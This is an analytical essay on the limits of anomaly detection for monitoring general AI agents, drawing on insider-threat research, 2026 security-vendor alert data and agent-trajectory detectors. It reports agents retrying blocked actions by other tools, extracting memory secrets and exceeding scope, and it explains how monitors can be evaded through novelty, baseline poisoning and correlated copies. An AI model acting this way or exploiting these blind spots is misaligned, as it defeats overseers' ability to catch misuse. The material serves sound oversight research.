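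Removing the overlap between normal and outside data doesn't always solve this. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is still not learnable for many standard types of model when there are infinitely many possible inputs. However much normal data the system has, it may still have to judge inputs unlike any it has seen, and some of these novel inputs will be benign.

Detection is learnable when the set of possible inputs is finite, normal inputs do not overlap with misbehaviour, and the model is flexible enough to represent almost any rule. With enough data, the monitor's training set will include every normal input, so it can flag anything else. An invoice agent whose log contains a short list of call types comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. An office agent that writes its own scripts would come close only if the monitor grouped the agent's actions into a few broad categories,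 which could put harmful actions in the same category as harmless ones.

Fang and colleagues proved similar limits for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), so the difficulty does not come only from choosing a threshold. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can be learnable even when no fixed amount of data is enough for every distribution. In such cases, an operator couldn't know in advance how many weeks of training would suffice.

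These theorems rule out a detector that is guaranteed to work across a whole class of problems, but a monitor may still work well for a particular agent and a particular kind of misbehaviour.

Le Lan and Dinh considered a monitor that has learned $p$ perfectly. For continuous data, such as times and volumes, $p$ is a density, meaning probability per unit, so it depends on the units. Suppose a monitor tracks how long an agent spends on each file. The density is 0.02 per second at 1 second and 0.001 per second at 100 seconds, so the 100-second file looks more anomalous. If an engineer records the natural logarithm of the time instead, this multiplies each density by the time in seconds but leaves the monitor with the same information. The values become 0.02 and 0.1, so the 1-second file now looks more anomalous.

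Their first proposition is that, for practically any ranking of the data points, there is a reversible way of re-describing the data that makes a perfect density model produce that ranking. Their second is that, with at least two variables, a re-description can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

This may help to explain why an image model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training pictures. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) describes this failure, which had puzzled researchers. Some blamed imperfect models, but Le Lan and Dinh's results mean that a perfect one could fail in the same way.

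The propositions don't apply directly to a list of action types, since renaming the types doesn't change their probabilities. But someone still has to decide what counts as a type. If the monitor records every outgoing message as "email", the office agent's message to the thief is routine, but if it records each recipient separately, every first message to a new adviser is an anomaly.

Le Lan and Dinh suggest using a ratio of two densities, as in the likelihood-ratio test, because re-describing the data changes both by the same factor, leaving the ratio unchanged. But this requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. They also cite a proof that no test can beat chance when nothing is specified about the distribution anomalies come from. Operators therefore have to say something in advance about what misbehaviour looks like, which anomaly detection was supposed to avoid.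 An operator could base the guess on past incidents or planted attacks, though a guess based only on data theft might give a low score to an agent that switches off its own logging.

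## What does the monitoring of people and programs show about broad and narrow roles?

Researchers have run anomaly detectors on computer programs and their users for decades, so this is the longest record of how the method performs on narrow and broad roles. The detectors have worked better on programs that do a single job. People are much harder to monitor, and Google's system for catching dishonest employees avoids part of this difficulty by comparing each person's behavior with their colleagues' instead of relying on that person's past habits.

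### Programs that do one job

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues monitored two programs on the Unix operating system: sendmail, which delivers email, and lpr, which sends documents to a printer. They recorded each program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open or read a file.

The baseline listed which calls had followed which others within a short window. In one of the paper's examples, a program normally makes eight calls in a certain order. Changing the fourth call breaks 4 of the 18 pairings that the monitor checks, a mismatch rate of 22%. The monitor ignores details such as which file the program opens.

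To learn sendmail's normal behaviour, Forrest and colleagues sent it 112 test messages of varied lengths and types, which produced 1.5 million system calls. The baseline had only about 1,500 entries, and almost nothing new appeared after the first 3,000 calls. For lpr, a smaller program, 534 entries were enough. They attribute this to the program's code, which doesn't change and makes its system calls at fixed places, so the same short sequences recur even though whole runs differ. An AI agent's tool calls aren't guaranteed to repeat in this way, because a language model chooses each one as it goes.

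All the attacks they tried left traces. With a window of six calls, successful break-ins caused mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%. The researchers also compared seven other programs, including a web server and a file-transfer program, with sendmail's baseline and found mismatch rates between 4.8% and 32.1%. So every harmless program looked more anomalous than any of the break-ins. That didn't matter, because each program was supposed to have its own baseline. But if sendmail had legitimately taken on file transfer as a second job, it would have looked far more anomalous than it did during a break-in.

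Putting both jobs into one baseline would stop those alarms but also make more sequences count as normal. Forrest and colleagues point out that if every possible sequence were normal, the monitor could never detect anything. They didn't test the cases in between, such as a program with five jobs.

They also did not measure a realistic false-positive rate. They wrote the test messages themselves and kept adding mismatches to the baseline until none remained. They expected the method to miss an intruder who logs in to someone else's account, because the programs would then run as usual, and catching that intruder requires learning people's habits.

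### People who use someone else's account

Security researchers call such an intruder a masquerader. *Computer Intrusion* (Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2001) tested six ways of detecting one. The researchers collected 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users, picked 50 as victims, and spliced stretches of the other users' commands into the victims' records. Each detector learned from a victim's first 5,000 commands and then checked the rest in blocks of 100. The data contained only the names of commands, because the researchers left out file names and other details for privacy.

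| What the detector looks for | False-positive rate | Masquerade blocks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that are new for the user and rare among others | 1.4% | 39.4% |
| Commands that are hard to predict from the one before | 2.7% | 41.1% |
| Unusual order over longer stretches | 3.2% | 49.3% |
| Ten-command sequences unlike the user's past ones | 3.7% | 36.8% |
| Blocks that compress poorly alongside the user's past data | 5.0% | 34.2% |
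| Unusual pairs of successive commands | 6.7% | 69.3% |

The researchers aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% with four of these methods, but all four exceeded it, one by almost a factor of seven. Thresholds that seemed right on old data were too strict for the same people's later behavior.

Even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table is far too high for everyday use. Masqueraders produced 4.74% of the test data, so about 58% of the first detector's alarms were real. If masqueraders had produced one block in 10,000, only about 0.3% of its alarms would have been real.

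Part of the trouble is that users often type commands that nobody else uses. About half of the distinct commands in the training data were each used by only one person, and together these made up 3% of everything typed, or three commands in an average block of 100. Schonlau and colleagues comment that unusual behaviour is generally easier to spot in a homogeneous community than in a diverse one, but they didn't compare two communities or separate users with varied habits from users with repetitive ones. They noticed that false alarms often came in long runs, as would be expected if a user had started a new project, but they didn't trace the cause.

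The first detector in the table was the simplest, and it did best when the researchers compared all six at false-positive rates between 1% and 5%. Taking other users' commands into account seems to have helped. When someone types a command for the first time, the detector adds 1 to the block's total if nobody else uses that command, but only 0.2 if 40 of the 50 users do. A user who takes up a popular tool therefore looks much less suspicious than one who takes up an obscure tool.

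### A detector that found novelty reassuring

Maxion and Townsend (2004), in *Masquerade detection augmented with error analysis*, applied a different detector, a naive Bayes classifier, to the same data. It estimates whether a block of commands is more likely to have come from the account's owner or from somebody else. They reported a 56% improvement in detection at a false-positive rate of 1.3%, which would raise the 39.4% detection rate in the table to about 61%. But when they examined the detector's mistakes, they found a serious flaw in this type of data.

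In further work, Maxion and Kevin Killourhy found "supermasqueraders", users whose commands escaped detection no matter whose account they appeared in. Salsbury explains in *Masquerade detection using fortified naive Bayes* that this happened because the classifier missed masqueraders when it had never seen more than a small portion of their commands.

This counterintuitive result follows from how naive Bayes usually handles commands missing from its training data. It gives each one a small placeholder probability, which shrinks as the training set grows. Suppose the detector is trained on 5,000 commands from the owner and 245,000 from everyone else. It then rates a command that appears in neither set as about 49 times as likely to come from the owner. Three such commands multiply the odds in the owner's favour by more than 100,000.

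So the erosion argument's third premise, that new behaviour raises alarms, depends on the detector. With this detector, an agent that kept doing unfamiliar things could raise fewer alarms than one that stuck to its routine, and so look safer to its operator. Maxion and Killourhy added a simple secondary check, which greatly improved the results. But if the check works by treating new commands as suspicious, it will also bring back false alarms about people who have started new work.

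These experiments used ordinary colleagues as stand-ins for thieves, and researchers disagree about whether that makes the test too hard or too easy. Schonlau and colleagues called it a worst case, because a real thief would probably behave more strangely than a colleague. Gold, Priest and Carter (2013), who tested a detector on a company network with over 2,000 users, thought the detector in Maxion and Townsend's version had a much easier task than detecting a new kind of attacker, because it used other users' data as its model of the attacker. Each point seems right to me but incomplete. The stand-ins are hard to detect because they resemble the victims, but having examples of other users' behavior makes the detector's task easier.

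*Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* describes a more targeted detector, which concentrates on searching because an intruder who doesn't know where a victim keeps things has to look for them. It also sorts commands and applications into categories, so a new text editor can count as more editing. On the researchers' own data, it caught every masquerader with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, which is still too high where misbehaviour is rare. The approach also relies on the account's owner having little need to search, whereas the office agent probably searches unfamiliar folders every day.

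### Comparing employees with their colleagues

Insider-threat systems look for people who misuse access their employer gave them. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues tried a prototype on eight months of real computer-use records. The records contained misconduct that the developers had neither seen nor anticipated. A combination of detectors found a large variety of it without using labelled examples.

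*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) explains how Google's system, which has been running since 2018, scores an employee's access to a document, database table or internal website. The system describes the resource by listing who has opened it before. It describes the employee by job type, length of employment and, above all, colleagues. These are the people the employee meets, reviews code with, or shares a manager or budget with. Two neural networks turn the descriptions of the resource and the employee into lists of numbers, and the access gets a high anomaly score if the lists are far apart.

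Facade learns without examples of attacks. Its training data pair real actions with the people who performed them, and also with people who didn't. If Alice opened a marketing plan and Bob opened a chip design, the system creates two false pairs by swapping them, then learns to tell real pairs from false ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, this ranks events by their lift:

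$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(a \mid c)}{P(a)},$$

where $a$ is the action and $c$ is the context, meaning the description of the employee. A low lift is suspicious. Suppose opening payroll files makes up 0.01% of all actions at a company, 1% of a payroll clerk's actions and 0.0001% of an engineer's. The lift is 100 for the clerk and 0.01 for the engineer.

An action is therefore not suspicious just because it is rare. If a payroll clerk opens a file for the first time, but other payroll staff have been using it, the anomaly score should be low. Comparing employees with their colleagues prevents many false alarms, since much of what is new to one employee is familiar to the others.

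If misbehaviour looks like an action drawn at random from the whole company, lift is also the inverse of the likelihood ratio used by the best possible test. Facade therefore relies on the assumption that a misbehaving insider will do what would be normal for somebody else. The test data in the masquerade experiments were built on the same assumption. Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies that a detector has to make some assumption about what misbehaviour looks like.

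### How well Facade works

For the evaluation, 15 Google employees spent two weeks trying to reach sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for a new device or unpublished AI research. They chose their own methods and left about 1,000 traces among the activity of more than 100,000 people. Analysts working down a list of events ranked from most to least anomalous would have reached the first of these traces after auditing fewer than 3 in every million events.

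But finding something in three of the four groups of targets required auditing 1 event in 10,000. Facade processes about 10 billion events a year, so this rate would require roughly 2,700 audits a day. Google found this prohibitively expensive and instead tested having analysts investigate the 10 most suspicious people each day, based on a week of activity. To stop repetitive actions from inflating someone's score, the system groups similar actions and counts only the most suspicious one in each group.

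With 10 investigations a day, or about 140 over two weeks, Facade caught three or four of the 15 attackers. The paper's headline figure, a false-positive rate below 0.01%, mostly reflects the limit on investigations, because 10 people are less than 0.01% of the workforce. The share of attackers caught, a fifth to a quarter, is more informative, though it assumes that an analyst who investigates an attacker will recognize the attack.

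These rates are still much better than those of the masquerade detectors. If they applied to the company with 100,000 agent runs a day, 10 of them harmful, it would get about 10 false alarms a day and catch two or three of the harmful runs. A security team could cope with that if it had another defence against the rest.

A version of the model whose training data ended a year before the attacks did about as well at these low false-positive rates, even though Google had reorganized teams and started and cancelled projects in the meantime. Its inputs were still current, because Facade updates its record of each person's colleagues every day and its record of who uses a resource with each access. The model has learned roughly that people open the things their colleagues open, and that remains true when the projects change.

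Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade's main limitation is that it can't detect misuse that looks like an employee's everyday work, such as an engineer stealing the designs for their own project. Google relies on other defences for these cases. The broader someone's job is, the more misuse looks like their everyday work.

### Do broad roles produce more false alarms?

If generality erodes anomaly detection, a system administrator should be harder to monitor than a clerk. Few published results allow this comparison. *AnyThreat* (Haidar, Gaber and Kovalchuk, 2018) reports results for three groups of employees at a simulated company. The table shows how the paper's own method performed at the settings that best balanced catching insiders against avoiding false alarms. Each false alarm is a four-hour period of activity.

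| Role | Employees | Insiders caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production-line workers | 300 | 12 of 16 | 47 |
| Salespeople | 298 | 18 of 21 | 88 |
| IT administrators | 80 | 8 of 12 | 3 |

The administrators caused by far the fewest false alarms, the opposite of what the erosion argument predicts. I think this is only weak evidence against the argument, because there were far fewer administrators, their group faced a different mix of attacks, and the detector learned from labelled attacks as well as normal behaviour.

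A bigger problem is that the employees were simulated. The data come from the CERT collection, which Carnegie Mellon University generated by computer and which many studies of insider threats use. Kantchelian and colleagues criticize it because its normal activity comes from random sampling under simple assumptions, whereas real employees are much more varied and unpredictable. They suspect that studies using it underestimate false positives. This nearly disqualifies the data for comparing broad and narrow roles, because a simulated administrator's workday may contain little of the legitimate novelty that would make a real administrator hard to monitor.

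In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the computer scientists Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why companies rarely used machine-learning anomaly detectors on their networks, even those that did well in published tests. They gave five reasons: mistakes do more harm than, say, a bad product recommendation; good training data are scarce; an alarm that only reports something unusual leaves the operator to work out what it means; normal traffic varies enormously; and detectors are hard to evaluate properly. The variety of normal traffic is closest to the argument that generality erodes oversight, but the other four would complicate the monitoring of even a narrow agent.

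*Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (Graham, Kukla and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem of interpreting alarms in a commercial insider-threat product, studied at a customer with over 15,000 users. The product raised alerts from written rules and from an AI component that looked for departures from a user's past activity. The head of the customer's security team said they valued the rule-based alerts more, because the analysts had helped write the rules and couldn't tell why the AI had flagged something.

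The rules produced nearly 900,000 alerts in 27 months. A single account that didn't belong to a real person caused more than 100,000 of them by repeatedly setting off the same alert. Rules avoid some of the problems that novelty causes, but software that repeats an action thousands of times can still trigger an overwhelming number of alerts.

### How agents differ from employees

Facade doesn't work on AI agents in its current form because it relies on meetings, code reviews and reporting lines, which agents don't have. Kantchelian and colleagues leave open how to describe an agent without these. Agents also differ from people in deeper ways, some of which should make agents easier to monitor.

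A company can run many copies of one agent. A thousand copies produce as much data in a day as one copy does in almost three years, so a monitor could quickly collect examples of most recurring kinds of work. The masquerade detectors, by contrast, had only 5,000 commands per person.

But copies can also go wrong together. Facade ignores a suspicious event if several people with similar colleagues did something similar at about the same time, because they probably had a shared business reason. This greatly reduced false alarms for website requests, and it is safe if corrupting several employees is much harder than corrupting one. That condition fails for agents that run on the same model, because a flaw in the model, or a malicious document that they all read, could affect every copy at once. The filter would then ignore the misbehaviour because so many copies were doing the same thing.

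Repetition can also corrupt the baseline. Kantchelian and colleagues added copies of the simulated attacks to Facade's training data, labelled as normal. With one audit allowed per 100,000 events, Facade could still find some attacks when each appeared up to four times. With 256 copies of each, it did worse than random selection, although the copies made up only about 250,000 of 10 billion events. A group of dishonest employees would be unlikely to repeat themselves that often, but a thousand copies of an agent with the same bad habit could do so in a day.

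Agents can also change faster than people. A new model version can alter the behavior of every copy at once, while employees move between teams one at a time, so Facade's good results after a year may not hold for agents.

Records of agents' activity can be much more complete than records of people's. Schonlau and colleagues had to leave out the details of commands, and Google excludes private meetings and doesn't look at the contents of documents. Privacy is less of an obstacle to logging an agent's tool calls, although the logs may contain other people's data. Even with more complete logs, Facade needs a stable name for each resource so that it can look up who used it before. Its developers haven't found a good equivalent for one-off commands typed into a terminal, and a general agent that writes its own scripts produces many of these commands.

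The most useful difference between agents and employees is probably that an agent usually receives an explicit task. Facade has to infer what an employee is working on from the people around them, which works because most jobs cover a small part of what the company does. In a company with 100 equally busy roles whose actions don't overlap, an employee's ordinary actions are 100 times as common for that employee as for the company as a whole, which is a lift of 100. Actions from any other role have a lift of 0. If an agent that works equally for all 100 roles replaces the employee, every action has a lift of 1, so the score contains no information about which actions are wrong.

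Knowing the assigned task would restore the distinction, as in the ten-type example. But employees seldom record a task for each thing they do, so decades of monitoring them provide little evidence of how well this would work. Real tasks also overlap, and a request such as "sort out the problem with the March payments" could justify opening almost anything in the finance department.

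## What happens to security alarms when general-purpose agents are put to work?

Security software designed to catch human intruders monitors the general-purpose agents that many companies now run on employees' computers. Two security companies published data in 2026 showing that these agents set off many alarms, nearly all of them over legitimate work. But most of the alarms come from written rules, not learned baselines, so the data are better evidence of how much an agent's ordinary work can resemble an attack than of how anomaly detectors cope with novelty.

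Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex dominate the data. They are quite general despite the name, because an agent that can run commands on a computer can do most of what the computer's user can do.

### Why agents look like intruders

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days in June 2026. The company's software runs on customers' Windows computers, where some of its rules block suspicious actions and others silently record them. Sophos took the rules that coding agents triggered, grouped them by the attacker tactic each rule targets, and counted the machines affected.

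Among the blocking rules, 56.2% of hits were for access to credentials, such as saved passwords, and 28.8% were for execution, which means running code in ways that attackers often do. Among the silent rules, 38.5% of hits were for evading detection and 34.0% were for command and control, the traffic between an attacker and a hacked computer. Sophos attributes the silent hits to agents making network calls, starting other programs and writing commands in styles that attackers also use.

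The rule behind the largest share of credential hits (42.6%) detects programs that decrypt a browser's saved credentials. Sophos found that GStack, a widely used add-on for coding agents, does this as part of its browsing feature. So a single design choice by an add-on's developers can set off the same alarm on many machines. Another rule, more than five years old, looks for a formatting trick that attackers used to disguise commands. Agents now format some ordinary commands similarly, and Sophos has adjusted the rule to reduce false alarms.

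Agents can also resemble intruders when they are blocked. In one case, Codex tried to download an installer from the official Python website. Sophos blocked the Windows tool it was using, so Codex tried several variations and, about ten minutes later, switched to a different tool, which Sophos also blocked. Trying another method after a block used to help distinguish a live attacker from a simple malicious script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

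This persistence also means that one harmless download can produce a series of alarms, so a single agent could dominate a count of alarms. Counting machines instead, as Sophos did, prevents this.

### How many of the alarms are real?

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports a larger study by Intezer, which sells software for triaging security alerts. Intezer reviewed about 16.9 million customer alerts and found that about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. It sorted these by what had actually happened.

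| Category | Share of AI-related alerts | Approximate number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | The genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop app sets off a ransomware alarm |
| Unsafe use | 5.8% | 4,200 | An agent copies every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file in order to read one |
| Real attacks | 0.02% | 15 | A phishing email poses as an invitation from an AI company |

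Only about one alert in 5,000 came from a real attack, and a company's own agent caused none of the compromises. The attacks came from outsiders, who used the names of well-known AI companies to make their emails more convincing.

"AI-related" is a broad category, as the table's first and third examples show. An installer can set off an alarm before the agent has done anything, and a phishing email may involve no agent. The figures therefore don't measure the precision of a monitor that watches only agents.

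Severity labels did little to help find the real problems. A single detection at one customer produced 55% of all alerts rated "critical". It flagged the use of a standard Windows program as a sign of an intruder moving tools between computers, but the activity came from a developer's coding agent setting up its working environment.

Intezer's automated triage software rated 79.8% of the AI-related alerts benign. Intezer ultimately classified 94.1% of them as noise, so the software must have rated at least 15% of the noise suspicious or malicious. That is worse than the hypothetical reviewer described earlier, which cleared 99% of false alarms, although a "suspicious" verdict does not always send an alert to a person. A human analyst received 5.4% of the alerts, or about 3,900. Intezer made both the verdicts and the final classification, so these numbers are not an independent test of its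 software.

### Does generality explain the false alarms?

The erosion argument is about behaviour that is new to a baseline. Most of these alarms come instead from rules written to catch attackers, which apply whether or not an agent has done something before. If an agent decrypts browser credentials every day for a year, a rule that detects this will still raise an alarm on the last day.

A learned baseline would probably stop raising that alarm after a few weeks, as the behaviour became familiar. But it might then miss a thief who did the same thing through the agent. This is the overlap problem from the ten-type example. Sophos reports that rules which once fired almost exclusively on malicious activity now fire on harmless agents too. That is good evidence that the overlap has grown on some computers, though Sophos says the shift is not yet large.

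It is hard to show that generality caused these alarms, because neither company compared narrow agents with broad ones. A coding agent sets off credential alarms partly because it has a wide choice of tools, and the invoice agent would have no way to decrypt a browser's passwords. But a narrow agent that only installed software might set off the download alarms just as often, and a broad office agent that couldn't run commands might set off hardly any. The alarms might depend more on what kind of work an agent does than on how many kinds it can do.

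The data don't give a false-positive rate either, because neither company reports how many actions the agents took. The rate would be 0.1% per action if the 68,700 noisy alerts came from 68.7 million legitimate actions, and 0.001% if they came from 6.87 billion. The share of alerts that were noise would be the same in both cases. Even fairly accurate rules would also produce a high share of false alarms if attacks through agents are rare.

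Fishbein reports that the volume of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, to nearly eight times its starting level. Increased use alone could explain this rise if companies were using agents nearly eight times as much. If use had only quadrupled, alerts per unit of use would have roughly doubled. Without figures on use, we can't tell these cases apart.

Intezer was also taking on new customers during the study, which could have added alerts. Elsewhere, Fishbein says AI's share of all alerts grew by 685%, which new customers alone are less likely to explain. The study also mentions 18-fold growth over six months, without dates. AI-related alerts clearly increased several times over, but the exact figure is uncertain, as is how much of the increase is due to agents' behaviour.

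Counts of alerts also miss some of what agents do. In Alspach (2026), *SentinelOne's Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is 'Flying Blind'*, a security company executive argues that conventional software for monitoring computers cannot detect activity inside agent platforms. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent From Human*, most organizations in its survey had trouble distinguishing agents' actions from people's, so the AI-related total may omit some alerts that agents caused.

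Intezer's 0.02% is the share of AI-related alerts that turned out to be attacks. It doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out any agent that did something harmful without setting off an alarm. Fishbein acknowledges that employees who paste company documents into AI tools rarely trigger an alarm on their own computers, even though data can leave the company this way.

### Alarms that are worth keeping

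Some alarms about harmless agents are justified. Sophos concluded that the GStack activity was almost certainly benign but still defended the rule that blocked it, because decrypting saved credentials is risky whoever does it. In another case, Cursor tried to write a script to a folder whose contents run when the computer starts. Sophos blocked the action but could not determine what the script was for.

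Fishbein thinks the 5.8% of alerts that concerned unsafe use most deserve attention. The main risk is that users start agents with a setting that lets the agents act without asking for permission. One agent opened a connection that made part of a developer's computer reachable from the public internet, apparently for a legitimate purpose. No attacker was involved, but one could have exploited the connection.

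Precision therefore depends heavily on what a company counts as misbehaviour. About one in 5,000 AI-related alerts was real if only attacks count, and about one in 17 if unsafe use counts too. The boundary between unsafe use and noise isn't sharp, because agents running without permission prompts were both the main risk in Intezer's second category and the largest source of false positives. An alarm designed to catch a trick called ClickFix often detected these agents, and only 37% of its alerts were benign, compared with 77% to 99% for the noisiest detections.

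The absence of an attacker is not very reassuring for the oversight of AI. Fishbein describes a case in which Cursor, probably while trying to fix a bug, used a known method of extracting secrets from a computer's memory. A monitor ought to catch an agent that oversteps its instructions in this way, even if the developer's request was innocent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of surveyed organizations had seen agents exceed their intended scope. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey. The result is compatible with Intezer's tiny share of attacks, because an agent can exceed its scope without an attack.

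The Hacker News, in its report on the Sophos data, recommends that security teams relax the rules on repeated downloads or oddly formatted commands when a known agent is working in its usual folder or downloading from a reputable site, but keep the rules on credentials. This would remove many false alarms without exempting agents from all the rules. A general exemption would be dangerous because attackers can hijack an agent. In one case the report mentions, researchers used poisoned inputs to trick a coding agent into running an attacker's code. Any exception that depends only on which program started the code could also cover code like this.

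### Do companies know what is normal for an agent?

In a survey published by the security company Abnormal AI in November 2026, nearly half of the security professionals surveyed called their organizations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, and about two in five called them very or extremely effective (Pogorelec, 2026, *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*). Geller (2026), in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*, gives the first figure as 46%.

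The second group is almost as large as the first, which the headlines emphasized. If general agents were impossible to baseline, the two in five organizations that say they do it well would have to be mistaken or using narrow agents. The survey measures opinions, not detection rates, and a team that has never tested its monitor against a misbehaving agent could easily be overconfident. It would be more informative to compare the answers of companies whose agents do one job with those of companies whose agents do many.

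Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in the result. Its *News & Press* page advertises a product that detects risky agent behaviour, so the company benefits if customers believe they cannot detect it themselves. Sophos has its own reason to present its existing rules as working properly, and Intezer benefits if companies feel overwhelmed by alerts.

Pogorelec reports that 76.2% of the survey's respondents said they had baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half had them for AI agents. About half also had them for service accounts, which programs use for work such as scheduled backups, and for the connections that let applications exchange data. Both are usually much narrower than a general agent, so they offer a rough comparison. If breadth were the main reason companies lacked baselines, far fewer should have them for agents than for the other two, but the shares are similar. This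 is weak evidence against the erosion argument, because a company can have a baseline that works poorly. Companies may simply have given less attention to software accounts of every kind.

Pogorelec's explanation of why agents are difficult supports the argument more directly. An agent may choose steps that the person who assigned the task never specified, and use systems that person doesn't normally touch. To judge such a step, a security team may have to find out what the task was, whose permissions the agent used and whether the step served the task. A record of past activity often lacks this information.

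A team may not even know which agent it is monitoring. Pogorelec reports an example from a software company's security chief, in which AI activity lasts only 30 seconds on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a company can create and delete on demand. The team might see the network traffic but not know which agent produced it, particularly if the agent existed for only one job. Such an agent has no history of its own, so any baseline for it has to come from similar agents or from the task.

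## How well do anomaly detectors built for AI agents work?

Several research teams have built detectors that learn from records of agents' runs. In tests on familiar kinds of work, the better detectors catch most bad runs and flag roughly 3% to 10% of legitimate ones. If one run in 10,000 is harmful and a company wants half its alarms to be real, those false-positive rates are hundreds of times too high. The tests also provide little evidence about generality, because most involve agents with a narrow job and none of the teams reports how often its detector flags legitimate work of a kind it has not seen before.

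### Learning which steps belong together

A detector can learn the most from an agent with a fixed workflow. One of the two test agents in *TraceAegis* directs patients to hospital departments. It calls tools to fetch a list of symptom keywords, find the department that suits them, and then get that department's checklist. The detector sorts these tools into levels by the order in which the agent normally calls them, then cuts each run into "execution units", such as the calls that lead to an orthopedics visit. A language model summarizes the conditions for each unit, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics. The result resembles the specifications that Sekar and colleagues wrote by hand, except that software learns it from normal runs.

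A new run has to pass two checks. The first looks for units that never appeared in the normal runs, such as a request for a checklist before the agent has looked up any symptoms. The second uses a language model to compare the run's details with the learned conditions, which should catch an agent that sends someone with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat department.

TraceAegis reached an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic triage agent and 0.936 for the agent that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer, using the best language model for each. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate, and a perfect detector scores 1. The reported precision and accuracy imply false-positive rates of about 3% and 6%. The F1 scores are high partly because half of the test runs were bad. If one run in 10,000 were bad, the clinic detector would have an F1 of about 0.006.

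The normal class consisted of 1,300 legitimate runs for each agent. The bad runs followed either an unseen, malicious sequence or a familiar sequence with the wrong content. No category covered unseen but harmless runs, which matter most to the erosion argument. The first check would flag a new unit whether or not anything was wrong.

Cutting runs into units prevents some false alarms. A patient with both ankle pain and anxiety may need a combination of departments that the detector has never seen, but each unit can still be familiar. Without the levels and units, F1 for the clinic agent fell from 0.965 to 0.756, and the false-positive rate rose from about 3% to 49%. An office agent that recombines familiar pieces of work could benefit in the same way, but not when the pieces are new.

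The researchers also tried the detector at a technology company, where testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The detector caught 132 of the 140 runs in which the testers had tampered with the sequence of steps. The agent follows a largely fixed five-stage process, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for this test.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trained a small neural network on about 5,800 good runs. The network learns to match each task with its own steps rather than with those of other tasks. It also learns to compress a run into 128 numbers and rebuild the steps from them. A run looks anomalous if its steps don't suit the task or if the network rebuilds them badly. Scoring a run takes about 32 milliseconds, compared with more than half a second for a language model.

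The normal class was more varied here, with requests to business assistants in fields such as banking and telecoms, and harmless tool calls from a data set on agent safety. GPT-5 made the bad runs by adding one to three out-of-place steps, such as closing a music app halfway through a search for new releases. F1 was 0.88 on the business requests and 0.94 on the tool calls, which implies false-positive rates of about 10% and 4%. But the normal test runs came from the same two collections as the training runs, so they probably contained few new kinds of work.

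Simpler anomaly detectors did worse on the same data than flagging every run, which would have scored about 0.63. Advani averaged the steps of each run and applied two standard methods for finding outliers, which scored 0.53 and 0.55.

The new detector also caught 86% of the bad runs in an outside security benchmark and 92% in a collection of failures by groups of agents. Neither collection contained any normal runs, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would have caught 100%. Advani defends reporting only the true-positive rate by arguing that missed anomalies are more dangerous than false alarms. That may be true of a single run, but people stop investigating alarms when nearly all of them are false.

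F1 also fell as runs got longer, from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more. Advani's explanation is that the 128 numbers can't hold enough detail to rebuild a long but valid run. Legitimate work can therefore look anomalous just because it is long, which would affect general agents if people give them longer tasks.

### Learning from examples of mistakes

*TrajAD* describes a detector trained on both good and bad runs, so it isn't anomaly-based in the strict sense. The researchers took good runs from 13 tasks in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation, and acting in a simulated physical environment. To create bad runs, they altered one step in a copy of each good run and had a language model continue from there. In the bad runs, the agent might call the wrong tool, get stuck in a loop, or carry on after finishing the task. The detector is a small language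 model fine-tuned on about 57,000 runs, roughly half of them good.

On new runs of the same 13 tasks, the F1 scores for good and bad runs averaged 82%. A version trained on four of the five domains scored 83.1% on runs in the fifth, simulated physical environments, almost the same as the 83.8% for a version trained on all five. The original language model, without this training, scored 70.9%.

This is the most encouraging result for the oversight of general agents. The detector learned what mistakes look like, and a mistake such as a loop looks the same in unfamiliar work. However, the researchers inserted the mistakes the same way in all five domains, so the detector may have learned to recognize artificial mistakes and could do worse on real ones.

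The score also counts false alarms and missed mistakes together. With equal numbers of good and bad runs, a score of 83.1% could mean a false-positive rate anywhere from zero to about 33%. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether TrajAD would raise many false alarms on unfamiliar work.

### Google's two-stage approach

In September 2026, Google released a private preview of Agent Anomaly Detection, a commercial product. A fast statistical pass scans all of an agent's sessions, then a language model examines the unusual ones in depth (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). In one example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until it has retrieved the whole catalogue, which is an unusual pattern even though no single request breaks a rule.

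Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a product that watches for tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, failures that spread or repeat, excessive resource use, and "rogue agents" that abandon their declared role or instructions. The product gives each finding a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the session is to contain a true anomaly, according to Google Cloud's technical reference.

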